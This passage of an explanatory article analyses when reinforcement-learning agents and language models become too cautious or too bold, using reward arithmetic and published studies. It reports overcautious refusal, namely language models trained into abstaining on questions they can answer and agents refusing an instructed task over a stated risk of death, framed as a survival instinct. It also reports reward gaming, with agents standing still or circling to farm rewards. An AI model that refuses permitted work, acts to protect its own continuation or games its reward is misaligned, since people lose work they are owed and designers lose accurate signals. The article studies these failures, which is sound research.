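Shen and Dayan could not tell how much of the timidity came from beliefs and how much from risk aversion. For a single decision, a mouse that expects a 10% hazard and has α = 0.5 behaves like a risk-neutral mouse that expects 20%. Either a pessimistic belief with a high α or a milder belief with a low α could fit a timid mouse's behavior.

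When the researchers set α to 1 for every mouse and varied only the mice's beliefs, the model fitted equally well, though it used six numbers per mouse to describe those beliefs. It fitted poorly when they gave every mouse the same beliefs and varied only α. For example, some brave mice settled on visits of medium length, which requires a belief that the hazard rises steeply after that point. Lowering α for a mouse that makes long visits only delays its confident approach and eventually makes it timid. The experiment therefore gives no firm evidence that mice are risk-averse in the CVaR sense. Their behaviour is consistent with foraging theory's assumption that animals maximise an average, if some of them start out with pessimistic beliefs.

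A second group of nine mice shows that the fitted values can mislead. These mice already knew the object and began approaching it confidently sooner than even the brave mice in the main group. Familiarity should change a mouse's beliefs about the object rather than its temperament, yet the fitted α was also higher for these mice.

Shen and Dayan point out that enough experience should make pessimistic beliefs distinguishable from risk aversion, because learning corrects the beliefs but leaves α unchanged. Testing this would require some real danger. If the true chance of detection is 2%, a risk-neutral mouse that starts out expecting 10% should become bolder as it learns, while a mouse that knows the true figure but has α = 0.2 will keep acting as if it were 10%. If the object is harmless, both mice should end up confident, because a hazard of zero remains zero however heavily the mouse weights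 it.

The test is easier with a trained agent, whose designer knows α and can change it. If an agent stays passive after the designer retrains it with α = 1, risk aversion is not the only cause. If it becomes active, the designer must still find out whether the risk-averse objective favoured inaction or the training missed a better policy. In a task as simple as the guarded maze, the designer can check by calculating the CVaR of the long path by hand and comparing it with the agent's score.

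## When does doing nothing become the highest-scoring policy?

The remaining source of excess caution is a reward under which waiting pays best.

Suppose that at each step an agent either waits, which pays s at no hazard, or acts, which pays m but ends the episode with probability μ. The agent collects m before the hazard strikes. With a discount factor of γ, waiting forever is worth s/(1 − γ). If the agent always acts, it must also survive to collect each later payment, so acting forever is worth m/(1 − γ(1 − μ)). Acting is better when

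m/s > 1 + γμ/(1 − γ)

Alternating between the two doesn't help, because the agent faces the same choice at every step.

With a hazard of μ = 0.01 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, acting must yield 1.99 times as much per step as waiting to be worth the same in total. If waiting yields 1 per step, it is worth 100 in total. Acting is worth about 75 if it yields 1.5 per step, and just over 100 if it yields 2. At γ = 0.999, the required ratio rises to about 11 with the same hazard and rewards, because waiting is now worth 1,000 and the agent has ten times as much to lose. A designer who raises γ to make an agent plan further ahead may therefore find that it stops acting.

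The condition resembles Brown's quitting rule if one rewrites it as extra pay against expected loss. Adding a penalty L for failing gives

m − s > γμ × [s/(1 − γ) + L]

### When waiting pays nothing, or less than nothing

The table shows how much acting must pay at a hazard of 0.01, with no penalty for failure.

| Waiting pays (s) | Acting must pay more than (γ = 0.99) | Acting must pay more than (γ = 0.999) |
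|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.99 | 10.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1.99 | −10.99 |

If waiting earns no reward, the agent should act for any positive reward, even if half of its attempts end the episode, because it has no safe reward to lose. Only a penalty can then make waiting the better policy. With m = 1, μ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the penalty must exceed 101. Li and Shi's language-model agents faced penalties but got no reward for completing the task, so m was zero and any penalty was enough.

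When waiting has a negative payoff, the hazard becomes attractive. An agent that loses 1 per step by waiting should prefer an action that loses 1.9 per step but has a 1% chance of ending the episode, because its expected total loss falls from 100 to about 95.

An agent may even seek out failure. *Unified Models of Human Behavioral Agents in Bandits, Contextual Bandits and RL* (2020) uses a version of Pac-Man in which the agent loses 1 point per time step and 500 if a ghost catches it, and gains 10 for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze. Consider an agent that has not learned to find the remaining dots. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, it loses a discounted total of 100 points by wandering forever, so it should avoid the ghosts. At γ = 0.999, it loses 1,000 by wandering, so it does better by running into a ghost at once.

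### Where the comparison with animals fails

A marmot loses energy while it hides, but a survival bonus rewards an agent for every step in which it does not fail, as if the marmot's burrow had a steady supply of food.

Agents also differ from animals in what they lose by failing. An agent usually keeps the reward it has already earned, so failure takes away only what it could still have earned. Past success, whether 5 points or 5,000, therefore gives it no reason to become cautious.

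This changes if the reward comes at the end. Suppose a robot collects one parcel per step, with a 1% chance of breaking down each time. If it earns a point for each parcel on pickup, it should never stop, and its expected score is 100. If it earns points only for parcels it brings to a depot, it is in the same position as the foraging animal that should stop at 99 units, and its expected score is 36.6. If it can visit the depot safely after every parcel without losing time, its expected score rises to 99. A designer can therefore make an agent less cautious by rewarding partial results, without making the task any safer.

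Lastly, the learner survives a failed episode. Suppose a failure only interrupts work for k steps while someone resets the robot. In the long run, a robot that always acts earns m/(1 + μk) per step. With μ = 0.01 and a ten-step reset, acting is better than waiting if it yields more than 1.1 times as much reward. But a robot trained to maximise its discounted return per episode at γ = 0.999 requires a ratio of 11, because its objective counts no reward after the episode ends. Such a robot is far too cautious if the goal is output per hour, though the same behaviour may be sensible if each failure destroys an expensive machine.

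### Standing still, going in circles and putting off a decision

*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) describes a well-known case in which agents learned to stand still. The researchers trained simulated bodies to walk by making random changes to a simple controller and moving it towards the changes that scored better. In four of the six standard tasks, the reward included a survival bonus. The human-shaped model, Humanoid, received 5 points for every step in which it did not fall, and the training method found policies that earned almost 5,000 points by standing still for 1,000 steps.

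The best Humanoid controllers averaged over 11,500 points, so standing still was not the highest-scoring policy. Mania and colleagues think it was a local optimum, a policy that scores better than any slight variation on it. Each early fall forfeits hundreds of bonuses. Over 1,000 steps, even a runner that earns 11.5 points per step outscores a motionless body only if its chance of falling is below about 0.2% per step, and a controller still learning to walk falls much more often than that.

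The researchers solved the problem by subtracting the bonus during training and adding it back when they measured the results. They also objected to earlier benchmarks that counted Humanoid as trained at 2,500 or 5,280 points, because it can earn almost 5,000 without going anywhere.

A reward function can contain an unintended survival bonus. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found one in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the agent's reward increases with D. One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so the agent receives a positive reward at almost every step, while the reward after the episode ends is implicitly zero.

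In their example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The first move earns the agent about 0.30 and the second about 0.48. At γ = 0.99, copying the expert is worth 0.77. An agent that goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing earns nothing for the step back but collects the first reward twice, for a total of 1.06. If the rewards stayed fixed, circling forever would be worth about 15, even though the agent would never finish the task, just like an agent that stands still.

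The bias also affected training. With this formula, a simulated robot arm never learned to reach a block quickly, even with 600 demonstrations. The same bias helped on Hopper, a one-legged body that has to stay upright. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so every step gave the same reward and the agent learned nothing from the expert. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score.

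The alternative formula, log D, is never positive, so agents trained with it may end episodes early to avoid further losses. The researchers solved this by learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of leaving it at zero. Finishing can then score higher than circling, and falling lower than staying upright.

In a third case, agents waited even though waiting earned no bonus. In *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners* (Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla, 2020), two agents chose between a large and a small reward, and neither got anything if both went for the same one. In one version of the game, they could change direction until one of them arrived, and they learned to put off the decision by switching back and forth endlessly. The researchers had to impose a time limit, with a reward of zero for reaching it.

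The inaction condition doesn't explain this delay, because waiting earned no reward and the agents discounted later rewards. Each agent may have been waiting for the large reward. If the rewards were 1 and 4 (invented numbers), an agent with the experiment's γ of 0.9 would do better to wait up to 13 steps for the large one than to take the small one now. Two agents that both wait this way can block each other indefinitely. The delay did not appear when the researchers reduced an agent's reward whenever it had recently earned less than the other agent.

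### When should a language model decline to answer?

For a language model, the refuge is "I don't know". Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ, and abstaining earns 0. A model that is right with probability p expects p − λ(1 − p) from answering, so it should answer only if

p > λ/(1 + λ)

The engineer C. K. Chow derived this threshold in 1970. It is 50% for λ = 1, 80% for λ = 4 and 90% for λ = 9. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. If abstaining earns a reward of *a* instead of 0, the threshold rises to (λ + *a*)/(1 + λ). Future reward doesn't affect the threshold because each question is a separate episode.

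Designers can use either number to adjust a model's caution. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining greatly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model abstain at any point in its reasoning for a fixed reward, and the size of this reward controls how often it abstains.

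Many leading models still guess freely. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) scores a test of factual knowledge as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the rule above with λ = 1. At launch, only three leading models scored above zero. The others would have scored higher by refusing every question, which earns a zero. GPT-5, at its high setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, for a score of about −10.

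The testing firm Artificial Analysis calls the second figure the hallucination rate. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined. The first four figures below come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and the last two come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

| Model | Hallucination rate |
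|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% |

A low hallucination rate is not necessarily better. Under an earlier version of the test, described in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon got 50% of the questions right with a hallucination rate of 15%, and GPT-6 Astra got 63% right with a rate of 51%. Their overall scores were almost equal, at 42 and 43. With no penalty for wrong answers, Argon would score 50 and Astra 63. With a penalty of λ = 4 for each wrong answer, Argon would score about 20 and Astra about −12.

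These rates also don't show whether a model is too cautious. Argon declined about 50% of the questions and Carbon 37%. Carbon's share of correct answers was 10 percentage points higher than Argon's, and its share of wrong answers was 2.5 points higher. If both models knew the same facts, Argon must have declined many questions that it had an 80% chance of getting right, which is too cautious for λ = 1. But Carbon is the stronger model and probably knows more. A direct test would be to make Argon answer the questions it declined and count how many it gets right.

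Artificial Analysis now combines its tests in a way that also gives a small reward for inaction. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy makes up 10% of the overall index and avoiding hallucination another 5%. A model that declined all 3,000 questions would get nothing for accuracy but the full 5% for avoiding hallucination.

### Training that ends in refusing everything

Penalizing wrong answers during training is meant to reduce guessing, but it can produce a model that hardly answers at all. *KARL* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, fell into what the researchers call an irreversible "abstention trap" early in training on factual questions with λ = 1.

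They trace the abstention to how the algorithm compares answers. It samples a group of responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose that six of eight responses are wrong and two are "I don't know". The average is −0.75, so the algorithm encourages abstaining and discourages answering. The group contains no correct response, which would have scored higher still and been reinforced. Such groups dominated early training, and the model learned to abstain before it had explored the correct answers.

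*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can collapse in this way even when it knows many of the answers. Suppose it has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and 20% on the other half, and λ = 4.5. Answering an easy question earns 0.45 on average, while answering a hard one loses 3.4. The best policy answers only the easy questions and averages about 0.23 per question. A model that starts by answering everything averages −1.48, so it can improve greatly just by answering less.

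Training that makes a model less likely to answer hard questions also makes it less likely to answer easy ones, because the same parameters control both. If the model's chance of answering is P, the strength of the training signal is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when P is 0.001. By the time the model has stopped answering hard questions, the signal that should make it answer easy ones again is close to zero.

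Developers usually add a second force, a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Che and colleagues show that this penalty's pull back towards answering contains the same factor as the first force and fades at the same rate. Meanwhile, the average reward climbs from −1.48 towards zero, so a developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. On 500 easy questions held back from training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time. When they cancelled the reward signal from the hard questions, it kept answering the easy ones. Training on the hard questions had therefore taught it to refuse easy ones it could still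 answer.

A larger, 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly, even though it already declined about half of the questions it could answer. It stayed silent for roughly 6,000 steps and then recovered, so the collapse isn't always permanent. But this was a single run, and a developer who stopped it after 5,000 steps would have missed the recovery.

Two conditions in the experiments favoured collapse. The researchers chose a mixture of questions on which answering everything loses points, and the model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first word. Two other methods, TruthRL and TIAR, used λ = 1 and reduced wrong answers without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues suggest that the training questions for those methods may have been easy enough to avoid collapse, since collapse at λ = 1 happens only when a model is right less than half the time. The Llama model did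 collapse at λ = 1, which shows that a mild penalty alone does not prevent it.

The training algorithm can also produce the opposite error. Many developers divide each response's score by the spread of scores in its group. In a group of 16 with one wrong answer and 15 abstentions, the wrong answer then scores −3.87 whether the penalty λ was 1 or 4.5, because a larger penalty increases the spread by the same proportion. When answers are rare, the model therefore trains as if λ were 1, and its confidence threshold for answering moves to 50%. With λ = 4.5, the model should answer only when it is at least 82% confident, but the algorithm also encourages answers at 60% confidence, which lose points on average.

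### Changing the reward

The most direct remedy is to penalize waiting, but the penalty has to be about the right size. Suppose that waiting gives a reward of 1 per step, and acting gives 1.5 with a hazard of 0.01. The designer subtracts c from the reward at every step, whatever the agent does. At γ = 0.999, the agent keeps waiting until c exceeds 0.95. At c = 1, waiting has zero value and the hazard no longer affects the choice. At c = 1.2, the agent should accept a dangerous action even if its reward is almost 2 points per step lower than the reward for waiting, because the action might end the episode. The useful range is therefore only 0.95 to 1, though at γ = 0.99 it widens to about 0.5 to 1.

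Shrinking the survival bonus proportionally reduces the reward that acting must offer to beat doing nothing, and it can't make the agent seek termination as long as the bonus stays above zero. But a smaller bonus also gives an agent less reason to stay upright early in training. The Hopper experiment shows how much an agent can learn from the bonus alone, so removing it may slow learning in tasks where the main difficulty is balance. On Humanoid, Mania and colleagues got better results without the bonus.

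If the designer removes the bonus but still wants some caution, an explicit penalty L for failure is easier to set. With no reward for waiting, the agent acts when m > γμL. At m = 0.5 and μ = 0.01, it acts until L exceeds about 50, when doing nothing becomes the best policy again. This limit is nearly the same at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999. Too small a penalty makes the agent reckless, so the designer can choose L by asking how much reward one avoided failure is worth.

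Raising the reward for the task itself also helps, but even a large reward may be worth little at the start. Suppose a task takes 100 steps at a hazard of 0.01 and gives a reward of 100 on completion. With γ = 0.99, the chance of failure and the discounting reduce the reward's value at the start to 13.4. A survival bonus of only 0.24 per step is then enough to make waiting better, even though the agent also collects the bonus while it works. Rewarding progress strengthens the incentive to start, but it can produce an agent that circles and never finishes. In Kostrikov and colleagues' three-state example, the reward for the final step would have to be about 15 instead of 0.48 to make finishing worth more than endless circling.

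For language models, Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, c. It earns a reward for being correct plus a Brier score, which is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and 1 − c² for a wrong one. The average Brier score is highest when c matches the model's actual chance of being right. The developer then withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold.

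The reward for being correct has to be large enough that trying to answer correctly scores higher than deliberately failing. With the Brier score alone, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence averages 0.79, while one that deliberately answers wrongly and reports zero confidence scores 1. If a correct answer earns another 2 points, the first model averages 1.39 and the second still scores 1.

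In the experiments, the small model trained this way answered about 80% of the questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The larger model answered 98%, with 94% accuracy. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state, so they have not shown that the method works when a model states its confidence in words. The method also lets a developer change λ without retraining. For example, a quiz game could show every answer with more than 50% confidence, while a medical service using the same model could require 95%.

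## Are agents trained in worlds with predators and hunger as cautious as animals?

The fairest way to compare an animal's caution with an agent's is to put both in the same danger. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) came close to this. Eight thirsty mice crossed a hexagonal arena full of obstacles to reach water while a robot hunted them. The robot headed for where it had last seen the mouse or, if it had lost sight of it, for a random hidden spot. It blasted the mouse with air when it got within 27.5 centimetres.

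A simulated agent did the same task in a copy of the arena. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal without being caught and a penalty of 1 if the robot caught it, with a discount factor of 0.995 per quarter-second step. The standard agent used TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the environment and plans a few steps ahead. The researchers then modified this agent to make it more cautious.

| | Mice | Standard agent | Modified agent |
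|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of a run, in steps | 14.0 | 7.1 | about 14 |
| Runs with a wait near the start | 27.7% | 0% | 32.4% |
| Overlap with the places mice visited | – | 20.9% | 86.1% |
| Runs that reached the goal without capture | 86% | about 80% | not reported |

The standard agent took a direct path even when it could not see the robot. Mice often paused near the entrance, and about 70% of their runs followed the walls, compared with none of the agent's. The average run lengths exclude runs of more than 50 steps, so they may understate how long the most hesitant mice took. Two other learning algorithms became just as bold after enough training.

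### Why was the standard agent bolder?

Discounting explains little of the agent's hurry. At γ = 0.995, seven extra steps reduce the value of a run by only 3.4%, so waiting that long would be worthwhile if it raised the agent's success rate from 80% to just 81.1%. If the reward comes at the last step of each run, the agent's results average about 0.58 per run under its own reward, and the mice's results about 0.67. The agent may therefore have been too bold even for its own objective. But the mice achieved their success rate against a real robot, and waiting may help less in the simulation.

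Han and colleagues suggest that standard agents are reckless because nothing in their training is permanent. An agent lost 1 point when it was captured, and then a new episode began. If the first capture had instead ended everything, an agent with an 80% success rate would have reached the goal 4 times on average before the robot caught it. With the mice's 86% success rate, it would have reached the goal 6.1 times, or 54% more often. Under the actual reward, the mice's record is only 16% better, so the agent had a much weaker incentive to be careful than real prey does.

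The laboratory mice did not face death either, but they inherited their fear from ancestors that did. They avoided the robot after a single blast of air, while the agent usually needed several. They also kept to the walls no matter how well they knew the task, so they may have been more cautious than this arena required.

### What the variance penalty does

In the first of two changes to the agent, the researchers multiplied the loss by 200 whenever it trained on a capture. This made the agent explore more widely and follow walls more often, but it still did not wait at the entrance.

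The second change was a variance penalty. The agent estimates Q, the return it can expect, for each action it could take in a state. With the penalty, it values a step as

r + γ[Q − α·Var(Q)]

where r is the immediate reward, Q is the value of its chosen action in the next state, and Var(Q) is the variance of the values of 400 sample actions there, as estimated by five separate networks. The coefficient α sets the size of the penalty.

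Near the robot, one move may lead to escape and another to capture, so the values differ widely. Suppose half of the moves there are worth 0.9 and half −0.9, while behind an obstacle half are worth 0.8 and half 0.7. Without a penalty, the agent prefers the spot near the robot, because its best move there is worth 0.9. With α = 0.2, that spot is worth 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.74 and the spot behind the obstacle about 0.80, so the agent prefers the obstacle.

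This is only a rough substitute for fear. The penalty depends on how much the choice of action matters, which is different from how likely the agent is to fail. If every action carried the same 10% hazard, the variance could be zero, while a harmless spot with only one path to the goal would still incur a penalty. Disagreement between the five networks also adds to the penalty, so the agent may avoid places because it hardly knows them. This is the opposite of the optimism that helped agents find the long path in the guarded maze.

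The rise in overlap from 20.9% to 86.1% is also less impressive than it sounds. Overlap measures only whether mice and agents visited the same places, not how often. Han and colleagues pooled runs from two modified agents, with α at 0.1 and 0.2, and pooling alone could have widened the coverage. Both agents also had the enlarged penalty for capture, so the rise can't be attributed entirely to the variance penalty. Training was unstable, and the cautious behaviour appeared only under particular settings.

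Without a success rate for the modified agents, it is unclear whether their caution helped them. If a capture literally counts 200 times as much as a success, an agent should set out only if it would succeed more than 99.5% of the time. The modified agents did set out, so either they had become very good at avoiding the robot or training did not follow this arithmetic.

### Foragers that can starve

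The agents in the mouse arena had no energy reserves, so they did not get hungrier while they waited. Two earlier studies gave agents reserves. In *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024) built a three-dimensional world with food and poison but no predators. The agent's satiety ranged from 0 to 100 and fell at a constant rate, and the agent died when its satiety reached zero. The reward at each moment equaled the agent's satiety.

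Some of the agents received their current satiety as an input. They often stopped in front of food before eating it, and spent more than twice as much time standing still as the others. They paused only when they were nearly full, which avoided wasting food, though an observer might mistake the pauses for fear. At a satiety of 80, a meal worth 40 adds only 20, but an agent that waits until its satiety drops to 60 gets the full 40. Agents with both a memory and the satiety input lived longest in every version of the task.

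Agents with a memory and no satiety input could estimate how full they were, but they did not learn to wait in this way. A designer who wants an agent's caution to depend on its reserves should probably include the reserve level in the agent's inputs.

Some of the smaller networks learned to do nothing and starved after 200 frames. They gained nothing by staying still, unlike agents that do so to collect a survival bonus, so these runs look like failures to learn. Sokoloski and colleagues counted how often agents ate each kind of food and poison but did not compare hungry agents with full ones, so their results don't show whether hunger made the agents less careful about poison.

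In the second study, *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) added a predator. They simulated prey on a small grid with a home that the predator could not enter, one food source outside it, and an obstacle to run around. The prey burned one unit of energy per step, could store about 15, and refilled completely at the food.

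One agent in the comparison earned a reward of 1 for each step it stayed alive. The other received no external reward and maximised the variety of its future actions, measured by their entropy, −Σ π ln π, where π is the probability of each action. Nine equally likely moves give an entropy of ln 9, or about 2.2, and a single possible move gives zero. A dead agent has only one option forever, so an agent that maximises variety avoids death.

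The variety-seeking prey ran from the predator when its energy was high and risked capture when its energy was low, as starvation avoidance predicts. It often lured the predator around the obstacle and then dashed for the food, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. The agent rewarded for survival stayed closer to the food and went clockwise in up to 90% of its circuits. It could not keep earning its reward by hiding at home, because there was no food there.

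Of these studies, the one by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues matches foraging theory most closely, but the researchers calculated both policies exactly, so neither agent had to learn anything. The comparison also can't show which objective makes prey more cautious, because the researchers made the survival agent move at random some of the time so that the two agents' lifespans would match.

The desire for variety does work against passivity. Suppose that, food aside, an agent must settle in either a cramped refuge with two possible moves or an open field with nine. The refuge yields ln 2 = 0.69 per step and the field yields ln 9 = 2.20, or 3.17 times as much. With the study's discount factor of 0.98, the condition for inaction in the previous section implies that the agent should choose the field unless its hazard is above 4.4% per step.

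The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot on each objective. The robot rewarded for staying alive stayed in nearly the same spot for long periods, while the variety-seeking one walked, jumped and spun around.

### Later worlds with predators

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) introduced ForageWorld, a large grid where learning agents have to manage hunger, thirst, fatigue and health while predators chase them. An agent earns 0.5 per step when all four are above half, and loses 0.2 of this for each one below half.

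Trained agents tended to avoid food patches where they had met more predators. Early in training, they stayed near their starting point for long periods. This may have had little to do with danger, since their prey wandered around and sometimes came to them. The researchers call this a "fishing" strategy. Anyone who had stopped training at that point could easily have described the agents as timid. After about 20,000 training updates, the agents abruptly began to travel further, and they gradually got better at dealing with predators.

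In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) let the reward function evolve. Each prey agent inherited a positive or negative reward for seeing a predator, then learned how to behave from scratch. Death was permanent, unlike in the mouse arena.

In three of five runs, most prey evolved to dislike the sight of predators. In the other two, most evolved to like it, but they also evolved a strong liking for the company of other prey, which may have protected them in another way. Fear was stronger when predators had larger mouths, which made it easier for them to catch prey.

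When the researchers replaced the predators with pits that took 10 units of energy, the agents evolved an attraction to the pits in all five runs that they analysed. Uneaten food had piled up around the pits, so approaching was dangerous but worthwhile. Brown's quitting rule would predict something similar. Unlike the predators, the pits stayed still and never changed in number, and a well-fed agent could survive falling in. The experiment does not show which difference mattered.

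### Language models and a lethal route

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a world based on Sugarscape, a simulation in which agents gather resources on a grid. Moving used 2 units of energy and staying put used 1. Each energy source added 50, and an agent that ran out of energy died. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

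The models foraged sensibly, but they gathered two to three times as much energy when the prompt listed nearby objects by coordinates as when it showed them on a text map. Researchers should therefore check that an agent can interpret its surroundings before attributing its poor foraging to caution.

In a separate test, the researchers told each model to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. The way was safe in one version, while in the other they warned in the prompt that the agent had to cross poison and would die soon after stepping on it.

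| Models | Obeyed, safe route | Obeyed, lethal route |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 33% |

All of these percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per model and route. If so, a fall from 100% to 33% would mean only four refusals, and GPT-4o mini's fall would mean only one.

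It is also debatable whether the refusals were too cautious, because obeying achieved nothing if a model died before reaching the treasure. On the lethal route, the models that always obeyed averaged about 7 steps north, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route, presumably because the poison killed them.

Masumori and Ikegami think the models absorbed survival reasoning from human writing, but they did not test this. Another of their experiments offers some support. Two agents with little energy and no food nearby could share what they had or attack each other. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the prompt added that it was a player in a simulation game. The energy rules were the same, so the model seems to have responded to how the prompt described the situation. This is easier to explain if the model was imitating human writing than if it was calculating its chances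 of survival.

All eight models learned from huge amounts of human text, so imitation alone does not explain why some always crossed the poison and others usually refused. Their developers' later training may explain the difference. A model that refuses may also just be responding to an explicit warning. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing each model before and after its later training, and by replacing "die" with a neutral phrase such as "end the run".

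Han and colleagues got a very different result when they put GPT-4o in their simulated arena. It entered without waiting, even as it wrote that it was "moving cautiously". They told it in the prompt to avoid the predator but did not mention death. They also asked for a move on every turn and did not list waiting as an option, which may have made the model look bolder than it was. Developers have since replaced all of these models with more capable ones, so the results are a poor guide to how current models would behave.

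### How to test the theory directly

None of these studies tests whether a trained agent becomes more cautious when it has more to lose, bolder as its energy reserves fall, and less cautious when danger is constant. The prey on the small grid got bolder as its energy fell, but its policy was computed rather than learned. A direct test should vary these factors one at a time.

To test the first two predictions, an experimenter could repeatedly offer the agent one more unit of something useful, with a stated chance that accepting will end the episode in failure. The experimenter would raise this chance until the agent accepts only half of the time, much as ecologists titrate food against danger. Stating the chance keeps a few unlucky experiences from distorting the agent's beliefs about it.

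An experiment could vary the value at stake by having the agent carry parcels that are worth 1 point each if it survives the offer and nothing if it fails. With 9 parcels, the agent should accept another at a hazard of up to 10%, but with 99, only up to 1%. The extra parcel is worth 1 point in both cases, so only the potential loss changes. As a control, the agent could deliver its parcels before the offer, and their number should then make no difference.

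To vary the agent's energy reserves, suppose each unit of energy halves its chance of starving, as in the earlier example of a small bird. An agent with five units earns 103.2 points if it survives, and an agent with one unit earns 200. Both can then expect 100 points if they decline the offer, so they have the same amount to lose. Like the bird, the hungry agent should still accept a hazard of up to 33%, while the well-fed agent should accept only up to 1.6%.

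Testing the effect of constant danger requires a different task, such as the one in which a warehouse robot has to repeat an earlier crossing each time it waits. The experimenter would train some robots under constant low danger, some under constant high danger, and some with only brief jumps in danger. Robots should tolerate the strongest warnings under constant high danger and the weakest during a brief jump. The experimenter should give the robots no energy reserves, because hunger alone produced a similar pattern in Luttbeg's simulations.

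The experimenter should also train agents in a similar world without danger, because otherwise a general weakness in learning could be mistaken for a response to danger. Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) found in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, stayed in food patches far too long even though there were no predators. An agent that learned a model of its world came much closer to the best length of stay.

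The experimenter can calculate the right answers to all three tests in advance, so the tests can show whether an agent is too cautious and by how much. An agent that accepted hazards of up to 5% however many parcels it was carrying would be too cautious with 9 parcels and too bold with 99. Testing an agent with numbers of parcels it never saw in training would show whether it had learned the general rule. Experimenters could then run a more realistic version in ForageWorld, which already has hunger and predators, though the best policy there is probably too complicated to calculate.
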